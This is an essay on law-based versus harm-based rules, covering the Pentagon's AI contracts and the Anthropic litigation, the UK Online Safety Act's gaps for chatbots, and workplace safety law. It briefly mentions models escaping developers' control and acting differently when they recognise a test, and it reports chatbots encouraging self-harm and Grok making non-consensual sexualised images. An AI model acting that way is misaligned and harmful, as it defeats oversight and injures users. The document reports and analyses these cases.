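OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The only policy it cites by date is Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The general permission refers to "applicable law" without a date, and the ban on letting the model direct autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", also without a date.

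If the department decided in 2027 that certain drones no longer needed human control, the ban would, on the most natural reading, stop covering them, although the 2023 testing requirements might still apply. The anonymous writers and the lawyer they consulted considered OpenAI's reading highly unusual. Interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of CDT likewise saw nothing in the published terms to stop the department from changing its policies. OpenAI might persuade a court to accept its reading with evidence that both sides shared it when they signed the contract.

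The date of the rules cited in a contract matters mainly if those rules later become looser. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data, the department would have to obey, whatever its contracts allowed. A company that wants protection against looser rules should therefore name and date each rule in the contract and state that later changes cannot expand the permitted uses. Anthropic's exclusions avoid this problem because they do not depend on other law.

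### What counts as mass surveillance

Anthropic's exclusions depend instead on the meaning of their own words, which is a weakness. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal publication Lawfare, supports the company's lawsuit but objects that "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in US law. If the Pentagon filmed everyone who approached its doors and compared their faces with those of known terrorists, that would be legal mass surveillance, as would filming road traffic from satellites. A broad reading of Anthropic's exclusion might even stop the military from using Claude to analyse vaccination records, or to check where Americans live in an area it might bomb.

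An officer can at least ask a government lawyer whether a use is lawful, but may have to ask Anthropic whether it is "mass surveillance." The vaguer the exclusion, the more power the company has over particular decisions, which was the department's complaint.

Wittes proposes a narrower exclusion for the covert gathering of bulk data on large numbers of Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or other legal process. It would apply even where the gathering was legal. But it would cover only acquiring data, so Claude could still analyse whatever the government had lawfully obtained. Claude could then build the nurse's profile from purchased records, although joining those records is what concerns Amodei most.

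A better exclusion might refer to what the model produces. For example, a contract could forbid using the model to combine records from different sources into profiles of identifiable Americans who are not under investigation. Traffic counts and vaccination studies could continue, since they don't require such profiles. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as an investigation, but the department could usually tell in advance whether a task was allowed.

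The weapons exclusion is clearer, but Wittes suspects it had little practical effect. The military does not currently use fully autonomous weapons of the kind Amodei described, and Wittes doubts that such weapons would pass legal review.

### The supply-chain designation in court

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, with different courts reviewing each. One statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that an agency buys. The Pentagon had insisted that only the law should limit its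 own use of AI, but it excluded Anthropic for what the company might do, without accusing it of breaking any law.

In the case over the first designation and the wider bans, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic at a preliminary stage in March and ruled for it on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Once the department installs a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a contract. The government was likely to contest the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's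 measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Two of the three judges who heard the case at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also thought the dispute over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

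Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The two courts also differed over how much Claude's past refusals mattered. Lin gave little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

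Neither court had to decide whether the government may lawfully profile Americans from purchased data. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. If the September decision stands, a company that refuses some lawful uses could lose both its contracts with the department and its work as a subcontractor, and other suppliers will have a strong reason to accept "any lawful use".

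## The UK Online Safety Act and content that is legal but harmful

British politicians spent several years arguing about whether the government should push companies to restrict lawful posts by their users. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms, search engines and some other online services to reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. An earlier version of the bill had a third category, lawful content harmful to adults, which ministers dropped in November 2022. The act therefore uses a law-based definition for adults and adds a harm-based one for children.

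### The duty that ministers dropped

The UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) gave "Category 1" services, broadly the largest platforms, a duty to protect adults. In the 2022 version, content counted as harmful to adults if ministers had put it on a priority list, or if it presented a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. Posts that promote eating disorders could meet this definition without breaking any law.

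A platform had to assess how likely adults were to come across such content, publish a summary of the assessment, and state in its terms of service how it would treat each kind on the list. It could remove the content, restrict it, stop recommending it or leave it alone. Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that had campaigned for a duty of care on platforms, called the belief that companies would have to remove legal content "completely unfounded".

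The government replaced the duty with what it called a "triple shield". Platforms must remove illegal content, remove whatever their own terms prohibit, and give adults more control over what they see. These controls cover some of the content on the old list. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act*, only Category 1 services must offer them. They apply to content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to abuse or incitement to hatred on grounds such as race, religion or sex. Adults who do not use the controls can still see this content.

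### The free speech case for dropping it

Opponents of the adult duty said it would create a "quasi-legal category of speech", as SCL's *DCMS announces Online Safety Bill to return, with some amendments* (2022) reports. Parliament can criminalise a statement it thinks is too dangerous to allow. Its members then have to defend the ban in public, and a court decides whether a particular speaker broke it. Under the adult duty, the statement would have stayed lawful while the government pressed companies to deal with it, and someone whose post was removed would have had no trial and perhaps no explanation.

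The bill let platforms leave lawful content up, but they had more reason to delete it, because hosting too much harmful content risked an investigation and a large fine, while deleting a lawful post usually risked only annoying a user. The culture department's press release *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* (DCMS, 2022) said the change was made partly to end any incentive to "over-remove" legal content. In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill* (Donelan, 2022), Culture Secretary Michelle Donelan said that control should rest "with individuals rather than anonymous committees in Silicon Valley".

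Harm is also harder to predict than illegality, because it depends on the reader. A frank memoir of anorexia may help one reader recover and teach another how to lose more weight. Graham Smith, who writes about internet law, argues that people must be able to foresee what a law requires of them. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), he applies this principle to users as well as platforms, because a platform may restrict a user's speech to meet its own duties.

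In July 2022 nine senior Conservatives wrote to Donelan's predecessor, Nadine Dorries, asking her to remove the duty. Slaughter and May's *UK government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content* reports that they feared a future government, including a Labour one, could use the bill to restrict speech. Ministers would have set the priority list by regulation, so this harm-based definition could have changed nearly as easily as one that depends on other law.

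### The case for keeping it

Supporters answered that platforms already make decisions about lawful speech by writing rules against some of it and using software to choose which posts to recommend. The adult duty would have made the largest companies examine those decisions and publish what they found. Without it, the "anonymous committees" still write the terms of service and can weaken those terms at any time.

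A law can regulate what platforms recommend without silencing anyone. If a platform sends a depressed man dozens of posts about suicide every night, it could stop doing so and leave every post online for people who look for it. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the act, told a House of Lords committee in November 2026 that the design of these services is not neutral and that companies control it, so it is fair to make them responsible for its effects (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

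The harm also continues after 18. Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died by suicide at 14 after seeing self-harm material online, told reporters that he could not see removing a whole clause as "anything other than a watering down" (LBC, *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill*, 2022). Filters help adults who turn them on, but people in crisis may be among the least likely to do so.

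Critics who feared compulsory takedowns were wrong about what the clause required, but it was reasonable to expect cautious companies to remove posts anyway. A duty only to assess recommendation systems and publish the results would have put less pressure on companies to delete posts, while keeping much of the benefit. The law-based definition that remains has not ended the problem, because platforms still have to guess what a court would consider illegal. Smith notes that critics of the act still complain of "baked-in over-removal".

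### How a platform assesses the same post twice

Suppose a user posts tips for hiding an eating disorder from one's family. The platform has to consider posts like this under both definitions.

In the **illegal content assessment**, an online service considers the kinds of crime that Parliament has made a priority, including terrorism and child sexual abuse. For each one, it estimates how likely users are to encounter the content or commit the offence, and how much harm could result, given features such as private messages and recommendations. It then chooses safety measures, often from codes of practice written by Ofcom, the communications regulator, and keeps a record.

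Moderators also have to classify individual posts. Under the act, a post is illegal content if they have reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no grounds to infer a successful defence. Encouraging serious self-harm is a crime only when done with intent. Whoever wrote these tips may think she is supporting fellow sufferers. Unless something suggests she meant readers to seriously harm themselves, the post is probably legal.

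For the **children's assessment**, the platform first determines whether children are likely to use the service. If so, it assesses the risk to different age groups from three kinds of content, none of which has to be illegal.

| Content | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography; encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of every age from encountering it |
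| Priority | Abuse or hatred on listed grounds, bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts | Protect the age groups at risk |
| Non-designated | Anything else with a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of UK children | Protect the age groups at risk |

The tips promote eating disorders, so the platform must keep them away from children, whatever the author intended. Adults can still read them.

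Although the children's definition is based on harm, moderators rarely have to estimate harm from scratch, because Parliament made many of those judgments when it wrote the first two lists. The last category is open-ended. According to the law firm Bristows, Ofcom's possible examples are "body image content" and "depressive content", both of which could describe many harmless posts. The free speech objection about vagueness is much stronger for this category than for the listed kinds.

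Both assessments can be demanding for small services. Smith cites a government estimate that the act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a forum can fairly easily recognise a post that promotes an eating disorder, but may struggle to judge whether a stranger has criminal intent.

### Evidence since the duties began

The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026) and the children's duties in July 2025. In October 2026, Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the children's duties (EconoTimes, *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content*, 2026).

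This is disappointing, but it is weak evidence against harm-based definitions. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the Lords committee that new online harms keep appearing, so a steady level of exposure might still reflect some progress. Woods said the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning. Ofcom's finding also covers only children's exposure to harmful content, so it cannot show whether the duties on illegal content worked better.

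Woods told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures that Parliament named in the act, such as takedown systems and age checks. If she is right, how precisely legislators describe the required action may matter more than whether they start from law or from harm. Another witness, Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, complained that Ofcom believes platforms have no obligation to scan for illegal content. He thinks the duty to prevent access to such content requires them to look for it. Using the criminal law to define the content had therefore not settled what companies must do about it.

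### Chatbots outside the act

Parliament wrote the act mainly for services where people share content with each other or search the web. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for tips on hiding an eating disorder. The duties that apply under the Act depend on how the chatbot produces the answer and whether she shares it, even if the wording is the same. If the chatbot answers from its own model in a private conversation, neither the illegal content duties nor the children's duties apply. If it searches several websites for the answer, those duties may apply. If she posts the answer on a social network, the network must treat it like any other post.

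The act's harm-based definition would cover the tips, but it applies only to certain kinds of service, and this chatbot is not one of them. This gap is therefore unrelated to whether the content is legal.

The rules on pornography give Ofcom limited power over some chatbots. Ofcom opened an investigation into the age checks used by Novi, whose companion chatbot has between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK (SCL, *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*). Those checks concern only pornography, although Ofcom had acknowledged reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm or kill themselves. This gap affects many children, since eight in 10 in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and both groups use them for companionship (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

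### The Grok images

In early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Grok posted many of the images in public replies from its account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later.

Only some of the images were already criminal. Ofcom (2026) set out the law in an update on 3 February, three days before the law changed.

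| Image | Before 6 February 2026 | From 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate or sexual image of a child, real or artificial | Illegal to possess | Illegal to possess |
| Intimate image of an adult, shared or threatened without consent | Illegal | Illegal |
| Intimate AI image of an adult, made or requested without consent but kept private | Not yet an offence | Illegal |
| Demeaning image of an adult that is not legally "intimate" | Usually no intimate-image offence | Usually no intimate-image offence |

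Pictures of women in bikinis were hard to classify because English law defines an intimate image largely by what it exposes. The definition expressly includes images of people wearing only underwear but does not mention swimwear, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini might be lawful even if one of the same colleague in underwear would not be.

Parliament had passed the offence of making such images in 2025, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. A man who used Grok to make a nude picture of his former girlfriend on 20 January and kept it on his phone did not commit this offence, but he would have committed it by doing the same on 7 February.

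X's own policy had the same weakness. Its safety account warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 20 January, this warning arguably did not cover the man with the picture on his phone, but by 7 February it did, even though X had not changed the wording.

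Ofcom could investigate X because X's users could see and share the images. It could not investigate the separate Grok app and website for creating illegal images, even plainly criminal images of children. For the app and website, it could only consider whether xAI had broken the age-check rules for pornography.

By October, Ofcom's investigation of X had reached the stage at which the regulator decides whether a company broke the law. Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company fixed this, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The children's part of the case was probably easier to resolve because the act requires a specific measure, age checks, which X could fix and Ofcom could test. Nine months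 after the investigation began, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had done enough about illegal images. The same article cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

Parliament responded mostly by making more conduct illegal. Under the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report that the person in them did not consent, and prevent re-uploads (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026). The act also created offences covering "nudification" tools and AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. Such models had been legal until then, even though the images were illegal. These changes extend the law-based definition to much of what happened in January, but they came after the victims had been harmed.

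### The 2026 power over chatbots

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to bring more AI services under it. The stated purpose is to reduce "risks of harm", but only those from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Ministers may extend the existing duties on illegal content, including fraudulent advertising, to AI services, but not the duties on content harmful to children.

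Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, said in March that the government's amendment failed to address harms to children. She said it left a child "entrapped by a chatbot" with nowhere to go for help, because the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The Lords approved a tougher proposal that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The House of Commons rejected it in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026).

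The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends limiting ministers' power to illegal content on the grounds that this keeps the power constrained and predictable. The argument is serious because the power lets ministers rewrite an act of Parliament. If they could also decide which lawful content was harmful, the nine Conservatives' 2022 objection would be stronger. But the argument does not explain why ministers may not extend the existing children's duties to chatbots. Parliament has already listed the harmful content, so ministers would not have to invent a new category of speech.

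On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use the power. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to present regulations later that year. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives content that encourages suicide as an example of the illegal material the new rules would cover.

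Whether they will cover it depends on how ministers handle the mental element. Encouraging suicide is a crime only if someone intends to encourage it. Under the Online Safety Act, providers assessing content generated by a bot must consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. The company behind a companion chatbot presumably does not intend to encourage suicide, so it could argue that even a reply urging a user to kill himself is not illegal content. Ministers can fix this, because the 2026 power expressly lets them amend provisions about bots. One solution would be to ask whether the reply would be illegal if a person had written it with the intention its words suggest.

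That would still not help the 15-year-old with an eating disorder. A social network must prevent her from seeing the tips for hiding it, but under the proposed rules a standalone chatbot could still give them to her if they were lawful. The EU AI Act, by contrast, bans some manipulative AI because of the significant harm it causes, whether or not the result is a crime. British ministers have another option in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April 2026, which lets them restrict children's access to online services (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). They could use it to keep her off some services altogether, but she would then lose any help those services might give.

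## Workplace and offshore safety: from following rules to controlling hazards

The Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots because Parliament wrote its duties for particular kinds of service. British workplace law once had similar gaps. In the early 1970s it consisted of nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, most of them for a particular kind of premises or process. About five million people worked in places that none of them covered, including schools, hospitals and airports. In 1974 Parliament added a general duty on employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a specific rule mentions the danger.

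### The Robens report

The idea came from a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. In its 1972 report, which Payne (2018) reproduces in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the committee complained that there was "too much law". Some regulations governed the making of felt hats, and others covered a lead process that no factory still used. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that new rules took an average of five years to get from first draft to final text, and that one set took fifteen.

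Most accidents involved no breach of a specific rule. About four-fifths of reported factory accidents had simple causes, such as falls, lifting and the misuse of hand tools, and the committee heard that perhaps one in six of these involved a breach. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents there involved a clear breach of regulations, so a definition of danger based on law would have missed the other 220.

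These figures make rules look slightly less effective than they were. If a regulation requires a guard on a machine, the accidents the guard prevents aren't counted, so the accidents that remain tend to be ones the rules don't address. The chief inspector of factories wrote in his report for 1969 that many once-common causes of serious accidents were now under control. The old rules had achieved a good deal, though adding more would probably have brought smaller gains.

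The committee also described a case at Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks. A factory inspector visited but could not tell whether the site came under the Factories Act or the construction regulations, and asked his superior. Nobody had settled the point two weeks later, when there was an explosion. The committee objected that officials had to work out which law applied when they needed to know which experts could best advise on the tanks. It did not blame the explosion on the delay.

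Robens and his colleagues also argued that the mass of rules encouraged apathy, because managers and workers came to think of safety as the inspectors' job. There is much less evidence for this claim. The Trades Union Congress wanted more inspectors and higher fines, and told the committee that it did not accept a general duty in place of specific requirements. According to Health & Safety Matters' *Lesson in safety* (2022), the writer Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together.

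### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

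The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Usually nobody does a calculation, because inspectors expect employers to follow recognised good practice. The calculation matters when there is no good practice yet. Suppose a warehouse installs a new kind of robot, and its engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the robot will crush someone to death. A set of sensors would remove that risk for ten years.

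- The sensors would prevent 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 deaths on average.
- HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, so the benefit is about £22,640.

If the sensors cost £50,000, or 2.2 times the benefit, they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. British law would probably still require them, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not *grossly* disproportionate. HSE has no fixed formula, but its nuclear inspectors start by treating costs of up to three times the benefit as reasonable for risks to workers. If the sensors cost £250,000, or 11 times the benefit, the warehouse would have a good defence for not installing them.

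The warehouse would have to prove that defence, because section 40 of the act requires the accused to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A minister refused to reverse this rule, answering that defendants should already have considered what precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2002, as CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* describes.

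The duty can change while the law stays the same. If the price of the sensors falls, or an accident elsewhere shows that the robot is more dangerous than its engineers thought, the warehouse may have to buy them, even if the law didn't require it to a year earlier. HSE also accepts that an employer may relax its precautions if good evidence shows that a hazard is less serious than people believed.

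### Piper Alpha

Detailed rules lasted longer in the offshore oil industry, where the Department of Energy enforced them. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum operated, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry. Vielvoye (1990) summarises his account of the most likely cause:

1. Workers had shut down one of two pumps for maintenance and removed a safety valve from its relief line. They fitted a metal cover in the valve's place, but it was not leak-tight.
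2. The platform used written permits to make sure that one job did not endanger another. The permit system failed, and nobody told the night shift that the valve was missing.
3. The other pump stopped. The night shift tried to restart the first one, and highly flammable condensate leaked out and exploded.
4. The explosion cut the main power supply and disabled the control room. The fire-water system failed soon afterwards, and scale would have blocked many of its outlets even if it had worked.

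Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen found these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety. Inspectors had noticed some deficiencies, and Occidental had been convicted over some of them, as the energy secretary told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). But nobody had properly examined how the company managed safety as a whole, and its managers took the absence of complaints about the permit system as a sign that it worked.

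Cullen concluded that many regulations imposed particular solutions when they should have set objectives, and that companies might put compliance ahead of wider safety. He still wanted detailed rules in some areas. He also blamed a persistent shortage of inspectors and the poor guidance they received. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* notes that the sociologist W. G. Carson had described "institutionally tolerated non-compliance" in the North Sea years before the disaster. Piper Alpha is therefore evidence against weak enforcement at least as much as against detailed rules.

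### What a safety case must show

The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that every operator be required to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*). A safety case is an operator's documented argument that a system's hazards are controlled. Ministers made safety cases a legal requirement in 1992 and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE.

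According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety and had reduced the risks to people from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. For a gas leak, an operator would typically identify where gas could escape, estimate how often it might, and work out how a fire would spread and how many people it could reach. The operator would then explain how the platform would detect the gas, shut off the supply and shelter or evacuate the crew, and why the cost of any further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

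The operator makes this argument and HSE specialists judge it. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Cullen also wanted operators to update the safety case regularly and after any significant change. He wanted them to audit their own systems, and the regulator to check a selection of the audits. Ministers have since replaced the 1992 regulations but kept the safety case requirement.

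California's SB 53 is a weaker version of this arrangement, because AI developers can release a model without a regulator accepting their safety framework. Legislators could require acceptance, but developers would have less evidence to show the regulator than platform operators have. Operators can use past incidents to estimate how often leaks and fires happen, and Cullen asked the regulator to keep a database of these incidents. Developers have only a few recent cases of models escaping their control. An AI model may also recognise a test and act differently, which a pump cannot do.

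### The American general duty clause

The United States has had a general duty since 1970, but it mainly fills gaps between detailed standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To establish a violation, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must prove four things:

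1. A condition or activity at the workplace presented a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

OSHA must prove all four, whereas a British employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The British duty also covers minor injuries, which the American clause does not.

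OSHA has used the clause against dangers it had no standard for, such as extreme heat. If a roofing company knows that its workers may get heatstroke and could easily give them water, shade and rest, it cannot defend itself by arguing that no regulation sets a maximum temperature.

Courts and the independent commission that reviews OSHA's citations have limited the clause by applying the four elements. In *National Realty* (1973), a foreman died after riding on the side of a loader. A federal appeals court ruled for the employer because the government had not shown what else the company could feasibly have done to stop him. In *A.H. Sturgill Roofing* (2019), a 60-year-old man collapsed on his first day of work on an Ohio roof and later died. The commission threw out the citation because it found that OSHA had proved neither a hazard from excessive heat nor a feasible way to reduce it. It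 remarked that the case showed how difficult it was to deal with heat without a standard.

OSHA's best-known case began in 2010, when a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA cited the company for letting trainers work close to the whales during shows, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the citation two to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented, arguing that some sports and shows are dangerous by nature and that Congress had not given OSHA the power to change them.

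On 1 July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of his view, in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025). Under the proposal, the clause would not require employers to remove a hazard if the risky activity is integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation" and the hazard cannot be removed without prohibiting or fundamentally altering the activity. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) points out that the reasoning could extend well beyond sport and entertainment, to any work with inherent risks. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, opposes the change because the clause protects people from known, preventable dangers that no standard covers.

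An exception for boxing makes sense because punches are essential to the sport, but an employer could describe almost any dangerous practice as integral to the job. SeaWorld said this about close contact with whales, yet it kept running its shows after taking trainers out of the water. OSHA extended the deadline for comments on the proposal to 1 November 2025. The clause keeps its existing meaning unless the agency issues a final rule. But as with the FTC's power over unfair practices, new officials could narrow a harm-based duty without any change to the statute's wording.

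### Deaths before and after

Deaths at work in Britain have fallen from more than 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to about a tenth of that. In an article in Health & Safety Matters, NEBOSH, a body that sets safety qualifications, credits the 1974 act with the fall.

The act probably helped, but the figures cannot show by how much. Deaths were already falling under the old rules. The Robens committee reported 17.5 deaths a year per 100,000 factory workers in the first decade of the twentieth century and 4.5 in the 1960s. Since then, as Ashton notes, whole industries have disappeared, and closing coal mines reduces mining deaths under any law. Accident figures also leave out most disease. About 14,000 people a year still die of work-related lung disease, according to the British Safety Council's *How Robens super-charged the safety system*. Many of these deaths result from exposure to dust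 and asbestos decades ago, so they don't measure current practice well either.

For HSE's 1995 evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed 21 offshore companies. Nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence, and some managers thought the shock of the disaster had mattered most. Companies had also installed emergency shutdown valves under a separate 1989 rule.

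HSE found evidence of "a substantial reduction in risk", but it was evaluating its own regulations, and the evidence came from calculations in a limited number of safety cases. Calculated risk can fall when an operator changes an assumption, even if the platform is no safer. By the end of 1995 the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

### The fair notice objection

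The main legal objection to harm-based duties is that employers cannot be sure in advance whether they have complied. A factory manager can measure whether a guard is as high as a regulation requires, but she cannot know whether a court will later decide that she should have bought a better one. The objection is most serious in Britain, where a breach is a crime and the employer has to prove its defence.

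Both countries reduce the problem. The American clause covers only hazards that the employer or its industry recognised. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that courts must weigh the likelihood of a danger against the cost of removing it, so it matters whether anyone could have foreseen the danger. HSE and industry bodies also publish guidance, so most employers can find out what inspectors expect.

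The Robens committee recommended that inspectors issue written notices ordering employers to fix problems. An employer that receives one knows exactly what the inspector wants and can appeal. The committee wanted prosecutions only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that caused or could have caused serious injury.

These answers work least well for new technology, because nobody has written the guidance yet. But a law-based duty would not necessarily be clearer. The employer in the earlier Colorado example had to predict whether a court would consider its hiring model's racial gap unlawful, which is at least as hard as estimating whether a robot will hit someone. When no specific rule covers a new danger, a law-based duty gives employers certainty mainly because it doesn't require them to do anything about that danger.

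Some critics complain that the British duty is too lenient because it lets employers weigh lives against money. The European Commission took Britain to court over the words "reasonably practicable". The British government replied that the phrase adds flexibility, and that judges in countries with absolute duties allow the same flexibility. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

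### Paperwork and the people who read it

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. Managers in the 1995 survey found the process too bureaucratic, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations with identical designs. Companies often hired outside contractors to calculate the risks, and the technical language made it harder for workers to take part.

The worst example comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the work anyway.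 Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and focus them on its main risks.

The ministry both operated the Nimrod and approved its safety case, while an oil company has to convince a separate regulator. That makes a repeat of the Nimrod failure less likely offshore, but only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to challenge the company's engineers. Woolfson argues in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* that free-market thinking has weakened offshore safety since Cullen's report. He describes how an inspection of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, revealed serious maintenance problems. Some of his sources said that 11 important safety valves had not worked properly during a shutdown.

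Returning to detailed rules would not remove the need for skilled inspectors. Piper Alpha's inspectors had detailed rules to enforce but still missed faults that Cullen thought were easy to find. Rules do simplify some of the work, since a junior inspector can check whether a valve closes. But judging whether an operator has thought of everything that could go wrong takes someone who understands the platform about as well as the operator does, and oil companies can usually pay such people more than the regulator can.

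## Vehicles, consumer products and the EU AI Act: dangers in products that comply

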